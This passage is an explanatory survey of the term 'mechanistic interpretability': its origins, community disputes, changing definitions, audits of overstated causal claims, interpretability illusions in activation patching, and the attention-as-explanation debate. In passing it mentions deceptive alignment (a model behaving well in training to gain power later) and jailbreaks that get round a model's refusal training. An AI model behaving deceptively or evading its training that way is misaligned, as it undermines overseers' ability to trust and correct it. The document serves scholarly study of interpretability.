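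Olah recalled in 2024 that a senior colleague at Google Brain had told him that "all interpretability is bullshit", because saliency maps had put the colleague off the whole subject. Olah wanted a name to show such sceptics that he was doing something different. When he started OpenAI's interpretability team, he used "mechanistic interpretability" for the goal of understanding "how the weights of a neural network map to algorithms".

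The team published its early results between March 2020 and April 2021 as the Circuits thread, a series of articles on the website Distill. The first article describes a neuron that responds to cars and takes input from earlier neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights show that windows at the top of the image and wheels at the bottom raise the neuron's value, while wheels at the top reduce it. Olah and his colleagues called this a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components that carries out a particular task.

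This explanation comes close to a mechanism in Woodward's sense. It identifies the parts, gives the rule for each one and predicts the effect of a change. For example, a picture with wheels at the top should excite the neuron less. The team could predict this without intervening, because the weights are the rules by which the network computes. They could still have misread the weights, so the prediction is worth testing.

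Olah and several of his colleagues then moved to Anthropic, where Nelson Elhage and colleagues published the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability in 2021. They described it as the attempt to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. This definition sets a goal but does not restrict the methods.

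The term therefore originally applied only to work that described the algorithm inside the network. It is less clear that the work also had to provide causal evidence. Saphra and Wiegreffe derive the name from "causal mechanisms", but the passages they quote from the 2021 definition and Olah's recollections don't mention interventions.

### From images to language

Elhage's definition refers to transformers because the team had switched from image classifiers to language models. In slides for a talk, Wiegreffe (2024) dates the switch to December 2021 and the team's report on "induction heads" to March 2022.

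Induction heads help a language model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", the model predicts B. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic traced this to attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. One head labels each letter with the letter before it. At the final A, a second head, the induction head, finds the positions labelled "A", which hold a B, and raises the probability that B comes next.

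Olah's approach was new in image research but much less so in natural language processing (NLP), where researchers had been analysing the insides of networks since at least 2016. NLP researchers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018, and the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave it its own track in 2020. They used saliency maps only occasionally and mostly studied neurons, attention heads and the geometry of internal values, sometimes with interventions. A name that meant "not saliency maps" therefore did not distinguish the newcomers from them.

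According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers' culture set them apart. Many came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they thought that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them would help. Until mid-2023 they published mainly on blogs and on forums where people discuss AI safety, such as LessWrong. Some argued against publishing at all in case the findings made AI more capable. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the group, wrote a popular guide in 2022 that avoids a strict technical definition of the field. He wrote that the field "feels distinct", and pointed to its culture and "research taste".

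### Four meanings

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings in use:

- Narrow technical: research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, explaining at least part of how it gets from input to output.
- Broad technical: any research that describes a network's internals, such as its weights or its activations (the values its neurons take on a given input).
- Narrow cultural: any research by the mechanistic interpretability community, meaning people who entered the field through that community or through work on AI alignment.
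- Broad cultural: any interpretability research, especially on language models.

Whether a paper counts as mechanistic can depend on which of these meanings the reader has in mind, as with the report on induction heads and three others.

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning (2019) used a linear probe to estimate how closely two words are connected in a sentence's grammar. In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", for example, "keys" is closely connected to "are", although three words separate them. A probe is a small model, usually a classifier, that researchers train to read a property from another network's internal values. Theirs worked well, which shows that the values contained the information but not that the network used it.

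Alex Turner and colleagues (2023) steered a model by taking its activations for "Love", subtracting those for "Hate", and adding the difference to its activations while it wrote other text. The text became more affectionate.

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) used a method called CheckList to test language systems by their behaviour, without examining their internals. For instance, if a system classifies reviews as favourable or unfavourable, changing a person's name in a review should not change the classification.

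| Paper | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hewitt and Manning, linear probe | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Turner and colleagues, steering | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, behavioural tests | No | No | No | If testing counts as interpretability |

Saphra and Wiegreffe give induction heads as an example of the narrow technical meaning and exclude behavioural testing from it. The other entries follow from applying their definitions. Steering is doubtful under the narrow technical meaning. As an intervention, it shows that the added values affect the output, but it does not identify the parts of the model that produce or use those values.

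The probe's entry in the narrow cultural column depends on who did the work. In a 2024 paper, Sam Marks and Max Tegmark also trained linear probes, to classify statements as true or false, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count that paper as the newer community's work. The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas wrote that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

Atticus Geiger, Aaron Mueller and others want a stricter meaning than any of the four, one that requires a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. Even the report on induction heads would not qualify, because it does not explain how the model recognises that "ABABA" is a repeating pattern of two letters. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this definition would exclude most early work in the field and that few people have adopted it.

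### A mechanistic technique from a "non-mechanistic" paper

Activation patching shows how hard the boundary was to draw. Researchers replace an internal value with one from another run and measure the effect on the output. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the usual procedure as three runs, which might go like this:

1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts "Paris". The researchers store its internal values.
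2. They corrupt the words "Eiffel Tower", and the model no longer predicts "Paris".
3. They repeat the corrupted run but put back one of the stored values. If "Paris" returns, that value carries information on which the answer depends.

Kevin Meng and colleagues used activation patching in 2022 to find where language models store facts, and then altered those stored facts. Their paper is known as ROME, after the editing method it introduced. In his guide, Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to ROME, but he classed ROME itself as non-mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that groups led by Jesse Vig and by Geiger had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

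Meng and colleagues used patching to locate the components that a behaviour depends on, which is the main reason to call patching mechanistic. Under the narrow technical meaning, the word fits their experiment better than it fits a linear probe. One could still defend Nanda's classification, since a technique can belong to a field without every paper that uses it belonging too.

The original contrast with saliency maps did not last either. Many saliency maps rely on gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would affect the output. Since 2023, Nanda and others have also used gradients, as a fast approximation to activation patching.

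### The dispute over rediscovery

When the newer community began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that it was presenting old ideas as new. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, who helped found BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper on reading and controlling models through their internal values "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of another paper's claims had already been published.

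Stephen Casper, who works on AI safety himself, made a longer version of the complaint in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, a 2023 post on the AI Alignment Forum. Between them, Casper and Saphra and Wiegreffe list precedents for much of the newer community's toolkit:

- Superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Olah's group popularised the words "superposition" and "polysemantic" for this. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had used "superposition" and "polysemous" in 2016 for word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words) that combine several meanings. Other researchers had studied the wider problem since 2012 as "entanglement".
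- Sparse autoencoders. These models rewrite a network's internal values as combinations of a few features from a large set. They became popular in the newer community in 2023, but Anant Subramanian and colleagues had published a sparse encoding of word vectors in 2018.
- Steering. Researchers have added and subtracted word vectors since 2013. The standard example is that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives something close to "queen".
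- Competing neurons. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a component that makes neurons in a layer compete, so that each represents fewer things. AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, already used a form of such competition.

Some of these precedents are closer than others. Subtracting word vectors to solve an analogy differs from changing what a large model writes, though both rely on meaningful directions in a space of internal values. Saphra and Wiegreffe also acknowledge that the report on induction heads by Olsson's team went beyond earlier descriptions of individual attention heads by explaining how pairs of them interact.

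The neglect of earlier work mattered most where that work contained warnings. By 2019, NLP researchers knew that a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the network. In badly designed experiments, probes appeared to get more information from random values than from trained ones. The reading lists in popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability started with work from 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who relied on them could miss these warnings. Casper had often heard people in the safety community advise junior researchers to start projects instead of focusing on the literature.

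Several commenters on Casper's post agreed and suggested further examples, including the overlap between a method called causal scrubbing and earlier research by Geiger and his co-authors. One objected to Casper's claim that reverse engineering a network amounts to program synthesis, an older field in which computers write programs to match a given behaviour. The commenter wrote that the field's work might be worth reading, but that calling this "reinventing" was "far too strong". Another thought that reinventing and reframing ideas is valuable in itself. Casper had already conceded that Olah's group seemed to know the research on entanglement, and that a 2022 paper from Anthropic discussed it much more thoroughly.

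Nanda accepted part of the complaint at a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023. He said the newer community had tried to publish at general machine learning conferences but not at the NLP venues where people pursued the same goals. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the ACL's former restrictions on posting papers online before review had also put people off. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, others in the newer community replied that its detailed explanations gave deeper insight into models than earlier work had.

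Much of the evidence for this quarrel comes from social media posts. Saphra and Wiegreffe also come from the older community and cite some of their own papers as precedents. But anyone can check the dates, and nobody disputes them in the exchanges that Saphra and Wiegreffe report.

### From "reverse engineering" to "how neural networks function"

Many NLP researchers have since adopted the term for their own work. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that they did so partly because it helps with funding and careers. Some writers now also apply the term to older work. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes in a footnote that the term sometimes refers to a particular community, but uses it more broadly to include "prior and parallel work" on language and vision.

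The field's main workshop has met three times, and its organisers described the subject more loosely each time. The call for the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024), at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), defines mechanistic interpretability as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks into human-understandable mechanisms". The organisers wanted techniques that "ideally involve causally intervening on the model". The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited papers that "advance our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". For ICML 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the subject as "the study of how neural networks function", which, taken literally, would include behavioural testing.

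These descriptions exaggerate how much the workshop's scope changed. The Alignment Forum announcement *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) already welcomed work on internals "even if it's not 'traditional' mech interp". The 2026 phrase comes from a short abstract, and the announcement *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invites work on "all aspects of mechanistic interpretability" without defining the term.

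The 2024 call is also inconsistent about what counts as mechanistic. It cites ROME and Turner's steering paper as examples of what people had done with "techniques from mechanistic interpretability", although Nanda, one of the organisers, had classed ROME as non-mechanistic two years earlier. Elsewhere it lists representation engineering, a close relative of steering, among the "strong non-mechanistic baselines" that researchers should try to beat with mechanistic methods.

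By 2026, steering clearly counted as mechanistic interpretability. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) includes steering vectors in its criteria for selecting papers, along with circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders, and excludes "black-box perturbations", which change only a model's inputs. This is the broad technical meaning of "mechanistic". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka start from a stricter definition, which requires translating a network's computations into "human-understandable algorithms". But they divide the field into methods that intervene and methods that only observe, and they cover probing, which they say researchers now often class as mechanistic.

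*Building Better Activation Oracles*, a paper at the 2026 workshop, is cited in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's internal values. Like a probe, it can indicate that information is present without showing how the network uses it. The paper fits the broad technical meaning, but an oracle's answers alone would not satisfy the narrow one. One paper does not show how common such work was at the workshop.

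### The dispute over "ambitious" in July 2026

In July 2026 a LessWrong post, *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, explained to people new to AI safety how the meaning of "mech interp" had changed. The post says the term used to mean reverse engineering a network's representations and mechanisms, and quotes papers from November 2022 and January 2023 that define it that way. It now means any technique that uses a model's internals to understand, explain or predict its behaviour. People used to call these "transparency techniques", and the old sense of "mech interp" is now called "ambitious mech interp".

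The author considered the change reasonable but warned that it could mislead people who read older texts. Someone who wrote in 2022 that mechanistic interpretability would detect deceptive alignment (a model behaving well in training in order to gain power later) may have been counting on reverse engineering, but a reader in 2026 could easily think the claim was about probes. Someone who learned the term in 2022 could also read about a "mechanistic" result in 2026 and wrongly assume that the researchers had found an algorithm.

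A commenter asked whether people really used "mechanistic" for things like linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms, and said that doing so would be "perverse". The commenter would keep "mechanistic interpretability" for the study of mechanisms and use "interpretability" for the rest, but said they weren't a practitioner and thought that unambiguous terms matter more than sensible ones. Someone replied "Yep" and linked to the posters from the ICML 2026 workshop.

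The commenter is right that the new usage makes the word less informative. If "mechanistic" means only "about internals", readers can no longer tell from it whether the researchers found a mechanism. The meaning has drifted, because the term originally required an algorithm, and a successful probe does not provide one.

The word "ambitious" does not fully make up for this loss, because people already use it in different ways. The post's author uses it for reverse engineering a model into understandable components, which would include the report on induction heads. The commenter uses it for understanding every step from raw input to final output, which that report does not achieve. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes an "ambitious" camp that hopes for a full explanatory theory and a "pragmatic" camp that mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases.

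The LessWrong author took the new definition from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had turned away from full reverse engineering. The team offered the definition as a useful one and said the field had no consensus. Its own programme was even broader than the definition. Asked in the post whether this work was really mechanistic interpretability, the team answered no and added, "Semantics are unimportant here." That is a fair attitude for a team choosing its next project, but the wording matters more to readers, who need to know what a finished result shows.

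### How often people use the term

Use of the term "mechanistic interpretability" has grown, but the available counts differ widely. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and found 3 publications for the term in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. Their search for "explainable artificial intelligence" found 1,963 in 2024.

The figure of 23 greatly understates the size of the field, since the 2024 workshop alone accepted 93 papers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain that such searches miss blog posts and papers that use the methods but not the name. Searches can also return irrelevant papers. In the medical database PubMed, most results concerned biological mechanisms, including a study of brain tumours.

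PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) gives a much larger figure of 415 papers at a single conference in 2026, or 18.4% of those on language models. Some of the difference may be growth since 2024. But the blog's category is "Mechanistic interpretability / representation analysis", which presumably includes much work that the narrower label would miss.

In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, the workshop's programme chairs, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), report that submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. They attribute much of this to the growth of AI research in general, but think tools that make papers easier to produce probably also played a significant role. Single-author papers rose from about 13 to roughly 200, and these were more likely than average to contain text that a detector classed as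 AI-generated.

None of these counts separates papers that identify a mechanism from papers that only describe a network's internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that current work "rarely makes reference to causality", but they argue from examples rather than a count. Finding out how often papers use "mechanistic" to claim more than their experiments show requires reading the papers and comparing each claim with its method, as two audits have done.

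## Two audits of causal language in interpretability papers

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and interpretability researchers look for the part of the model responsible for the refusals. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses this search as an example to show how strong a claim each kind of experiment supports.

If a probe can predict from the internal values at one layer whether a model refused a prompt, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might detect violent language, for example, and affect both the values at the later layer and the decision to refuse.

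If researchers overwrite the values at one layer and the model refuses more often, they can say that intervening at that layer changes how often the model refuses under the conditions they tested. They cannot call the layer "the refusal mechanism", because other parts of the model may have the same effect. They also do not know whether the result holds for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training.

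The third kind of question concerns a single event. For example, after a jailbreak works, researchers may ask what change to the internal values would have made the model refuse that prompt. The answer applies only to that prompt. Unlike a doctor, who cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one value changed. Joshi and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this is enough to answer a counterfactual question. Their scoring guide places single-prompt patching on the third rung of the causal ladder, but elsewhere they write that patching lacks the model of the system that a counterfactual requires.

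### Scoring 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues then ran a pilot study of how often papers claim more than their methods show. They scored 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, recording the highest rung each claim's method can reach and the rung its wording implies. The claim gap is how many rungs the wording is above the method.

The scoring guide puts probing on rung 1, and patching, steering and ablation (switching a component off) on rung 2. It puts the wording "is decodable from" on rung 1, "mediates" on rung 2, and "encodes", "computes", "stores" and "the circuit" on rung 3.

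One of the guide's sample sentences, "Sentiment information is linearly decodable from layer 6", has rung 1 wording, so the gap is 0 if the evidence is a probe. Another, "The model encodes subject-verb agreement in this subspace" (a subspace is a set of directions in the space of internal values), has rung 3 wording because of "encodes". Its gap is 2 if the evidence is a probe and 1 if it is a patching experiment.

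One claim had no method to score. Of the other 185, 53.5% had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 63%. The gap was one rung for 41.1% of the 185 claims and two rungs for 12.4%. Typically, a paper reported a patching experiment and described the result in rung 3 language.

The average share of claims with a gap was 64% in the 16 papers on circuit discovery and 35% in the seven on applied work. The rate was about the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%).

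### How far to trust the scores

The results depend on treating "encodes" as a rung 3 word. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often use it informally to mean "is decodable from", and a checklist at the end of their paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim, which is rung 1. A paper that reports a probe and says "encodes" therefore has no gap under the checklist but the largest possible gap under the scoring guide.

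"The circuit" is also a problem because the definite article suggests that no other circuit produces the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues explain that uniqueness is separate from the rungs, because a researcher could know everything about one circuit and still not know whether there is a second. The guide still scores the phrase as rung 3. The phrase may well mislead readers, but scoring it this way means the gap measures two different kinds of overstatement. When Joshi and colleagues cleared the 12 claims whose gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb, the overall rate fell to 47.0%.

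Language models scored the claims, and Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set of scores. People checked 43 claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of them, mostly to fix the recorded location of the claim in the paper. People also judged about 25 claims used to calibrate the scoring, but Joshi and colleagues don't report how often these judgments matched the model's.

Seven models then scored all 186 claims again using the same guide. Joshi and colleagues had set a target in advance of an agreement score above 0.6 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). The models' agreement was 0.66 on what the methods could show but only 0.56 on what the wording implied. The share of claims with a gap between the two ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9% of claims with a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in the original session, where it had search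 tools and human oversight.

The confidence interval accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of model. Joshi and colleagues conclude that 47% to 54% of claims have a gap, depending on the coding rules. Given the reruns, "between a third and two thirds" would be a safer estimate.

The guide also scores "may encode" the same as "encodes", which seems unfair to careful authors but probably made little difference, since the scoring notes mention an explicit hedge for only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap. A caveat in the discussion section that other circuits may exist also earns no credit, and the pilot did not count how often such caveats appeared.

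Joshi and colleagues did not pick the papers at random, and they give no rates by year. Their pilot therefore cannot show how common gaps are across the field or whether wording has become looser over time.

They also warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One paper they used for calibration claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. This claim was one or two rungs above what its methods supported, but several groups have since replicated the paper's results.

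### Unstated assumptions

A claim can match its method's rung and still be wrong. In a trial that vaccinates half of a village, the vaccinated people may stop infecting their neighbours. Both halves then stay healthy, and the vaccine looks useless. The researchers intervened properly, but their comparison works only if one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's health. That condition is an identification assumption, which must hold before data can support a particular causal conclusion.

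Economists usually state their identification assumptions near the start of a paper. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that mechanistic interpretability papers should do the same whenever they make causal claims. They examined ten papers, chosen to cover several methods, and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none.

They also looked for papers that treat a validation score as causal support. A validation score measures how well an experiment turned out, such as how much a patch changed the model's answer or how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. It does not show why the result singles out the proposed mechanism. Five of the ten papers relied on such a score without separating the two questions, and three more did so with caveats. The other two separated the questions, and both were mainly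 about how validation can fail.

The missing section is partly a formatting issue, since six papers did discuss assumptions somewhere. The count of five is more informative, but it depends on one coder's judgment.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers, using two coders. They again found no paper with a dedicated section on assumptions, and they call this result robust. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year. Abstracts rarely mention such a section, so the count could easily have been zero even if every paper had one.

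The coders judged that 19 of the 30 papers met a strict rule for using a validation score in place of an assumption, and 26 met a permissive one. Their agreement score was only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement strengthens their case because it shows that papers do not state assumptions in a recognisable way. It seems at least as likely that the coders disagreed because they had only abstracts to read.

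### A patch that takes the wrong route

Lin and Liu have better evidence in two cases where later researchers showed that an unstated assumption could fail. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe one of these cases in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Researchers often suspect that a concept corresponds to a direction, a particular combination of a model's internal values. They test this by patching along the direction, which means shifting the values until their position along it matches the position in another run, while leaving everything else unchanged. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the output as expected even if the model never uses that direction.

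Their example is a network that takes a number x and computes three hidden values and an output:

- h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
- output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x, and the signal travels through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁. It would change if h₂ changed, but h₂ is always 0.

With x = 1 the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and with x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should.

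Patching along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally changes their sum from 1, its value in the first run, to 5, its value in the second. The patch adds 2 to each, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The size of the shift came from the difference in h₁ between the runs, though h₁ does not affect the output, and the shift pushed h₂ to a value it never has in normal use. The result makes it look, wrongly, as if the researchers have found where the network stores its input.

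Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced this to a circuit in which some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use the signal to copy the other name. According to Wang's team, a layer of neurons between these two groups of heads contributes little.

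Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in that layer so that patching along it would reverse the signal. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared, with 100% meaning that no preference was left on average. They then removed the part of the direction that cannot affect anything later in the model, and repeated the test. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They removed the part of that direction that the main name-copying heads cannot read.

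| What they patched | Layer of neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the values at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the disconnected part hardly changes the effect in the residual stream, but removes most of it in the layer of neurons. Patching that whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

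It would be accurate to write that "patching along this direction weakens the preference for the correct name", but "the model represents the name's position in this direction" would go too far because it assumes that the patch works by the route the model normally uses.

Researchers can make the same mistake about where a model stores facts. The ROME method edits a fact by changing the weights of one layer, and Peter Hase and colleagues found that such edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that, across a range of layers, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to a change along one direction, so it too can activate a pathway that the model did not use before. A successful edit therefore does not show that the layer "stored" the fact.

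A statement of assumptions might have caught this earlier, because anyone who had to write "this patch acts only through the model's usual route" would have had a reason to check. Lin and Liu call this assumption "pathway exclusivity" and define it as patching not activating dormant parallel circuits. The assumption is much easier to write down now that Makelov and colleagues have found such a circuit, but the general worry is old, since a placebo effect also works by a route the experimenter did not intend.

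Lin and Liu's account of the paper by Makelov and colleagues is unreliable. They write that activating a direction at right angles to the feature produced the same change, but the paper's main evidence was the drop from 46.7% to 13.5%. They also say that Makelov and colleagues assumed the patched subspace was the sole cause of the effect, which is close to the assumption the paper criticizes.

They present the finding as a failure of the kind of claim Wang's team made, although Makelov and colleagues relied on Wang's circuit to argue that the direction was misleading. Finally, they complain that Wang's team never engaged with the concern about parallel pathways. Wang's paper came first, and Makelov and colleagues credit it with finding backup heads that perform much the same function as the main ones.

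### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called their result an "interpretability illusion". Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the method used to train the direction, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the supposed illusions are facts about how networks represent things, and that a good method should find them.

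Wu and colleagues argue that the test for illusions also rejects correct answers. In the three-value network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. The direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), which splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They patched with the remainder alone and got an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify even h₃ as an illusion.

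Their result depends on the length of the remainder, which is less than half that of the original direction. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and stretching the remainder to that length gives the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but by this arithmetic it would reduce it. However, the misleading direction's remainder points the same way, so it also gives 5 after rescaling, and the test still cannot distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this small network.

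Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in that case, because a different choice of coordinates would swap the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, such a change of coordinates would have to mix values from different components, which they think have different functions.

Wu and colleagues also consider the effect in GPT-2 too small to count. The patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half of the preference for the correct name. Wu and colleagues reply that half of a tiny preference is negligible, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but GPT-2 began with average odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the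 correct name. Removing 46.7% of that preference, measured in log odds, leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1.

Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it is unsurprising that some direction could turn one known answer into the other.

The two groups mostly agree about GPT-2 itself. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results, with the patch succeeding in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the layer of neurons. Both groups conclude that the layer gives the model little or no information about the position of the name.

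They disagree about what it would mean if a strong effect depended on disconnected values. Makelov and colleagues admit that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely because, by their argument, a direction of this kind should exist in every such layer between two communicating parts of a model, and it would be odd if all those layers were involved.

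### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

The other failure concerns sparse autoencoders. Calling what they find "the features" of a language model suggests that there is one correct list, and some researchers had conjectured that a large enough autoencoder would recover it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether the lists are complete and whether their features can be broken down further.

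To test completeness, they trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small and moved features from a larger one into a smaller one. If the smaller one then reproduced the layer's values more accurately, it had been missing something. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 (about 43%) had no close match in an autoencoder with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller autoencoder was noticeably less accurate on text where that feature was active.

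A larger autoencoder is therefore more complete, but its features tend to be combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could learn six features and use two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. A larger one could learn all nine combinations and use only "blue square". Training rewards autoencoders for using few features at a time, so it favours the nine combinations, although they contain no new information.

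Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 features of a first one. The second autoencoder split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. To check these splits, they gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the original feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

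The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original features. The experiment also broke down the autoencoder's features without intervening on the language model, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 assembles "Einstein" from these parts when it runs. Leask and colleagues studied two language models and did not study the very largest autoencoders. They remain unsure whether a single correct list exists.

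Lin and Liu report that about a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one, but the figure for this pair is 43%. They also say that earlier papers on sparse autoencoders could not have anticipated the problem because those papers never stated their assumptions. But Leask and colleagues credit one of those papers, by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, with predicting in 2023 that training would favour combined features.

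Joshi and colleagues cite more general mathematical results, from 1999 and 2019, showing that data cannot reveal the hidden variables behind it without further assumptions. An author who asked in 2023 whether "the features" were unique could have found those results. A safer description would name the autoencoder and its size, as in "an autoencoder with 49,152 features learned one that responds to Einstein". Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task.

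## Faithful explanations: attention maps and circuits

Researchers can test only indirectly whether an explanation is faithful, because they rarely know how the model reached its output. In 2019 two pairs of researchers applied different tests to attention maps and published papers with opposing titles.

People often presented an attention map as the reason for a language system's answer. Many systems of the time read a text word by word and produced a list of numbers for each position. An attention layer then gave each position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the system answered from the weighted average of the lists. The map showed each word coloured by its weight.

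### The attention dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention maps are faithful, the attention weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to different answers. They tested this on tasks that included judging film reviews, answering questions and recognising illnesses from hospital discharge summaries.

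"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word in turn. It scored the agreement between two rankings of the words, with 0 for no relationship and 1 for the same order. Attention and gradients had an average score of 0.37 on IMDb film reviews, but only about 0.1 when the task was telling hockey posts from baseball posts. In simpler systems that process each word separately, agreement was much higher, at about 0.65 on the film reviews.

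Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the system fixed. In one negative review, the system put a high weight on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. They found other weights that emphasized "was" instead and produced the same probability. When they shuffled the original weights 100 times, the median change in the output was 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find weights almost as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by at most 0.01 for text classification or 0.05 for question answering.

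A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three positions each hold information from the whole review, and would contribute −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7 to the final score. The score is a weighted average of these, so it lies between −4.7 and −4.5, and the probability stays between 0.009 and 0.011 whatever the weights are. If each position held information about its own word only, the contributions might be 0, 0 and −14, and moving the weight off the third word would change the answer. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing of information across positions was the cause. In some cases, such as discharge summaries that indicated diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because it depends on only a few words.

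Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients and deletions but objected to their experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set those weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a trained part of the system normally computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that nobody had shown that any trained system would produce such weights. They also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so finding a second one does not refute the first.

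They proposed four tests:

- They replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On two news datasets this barely reduced performance, so they dropped those datasets, on the grounds that attention cannot explain much where the system does not need it.
- They retrained the system from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes the alternative weights there less impressive.
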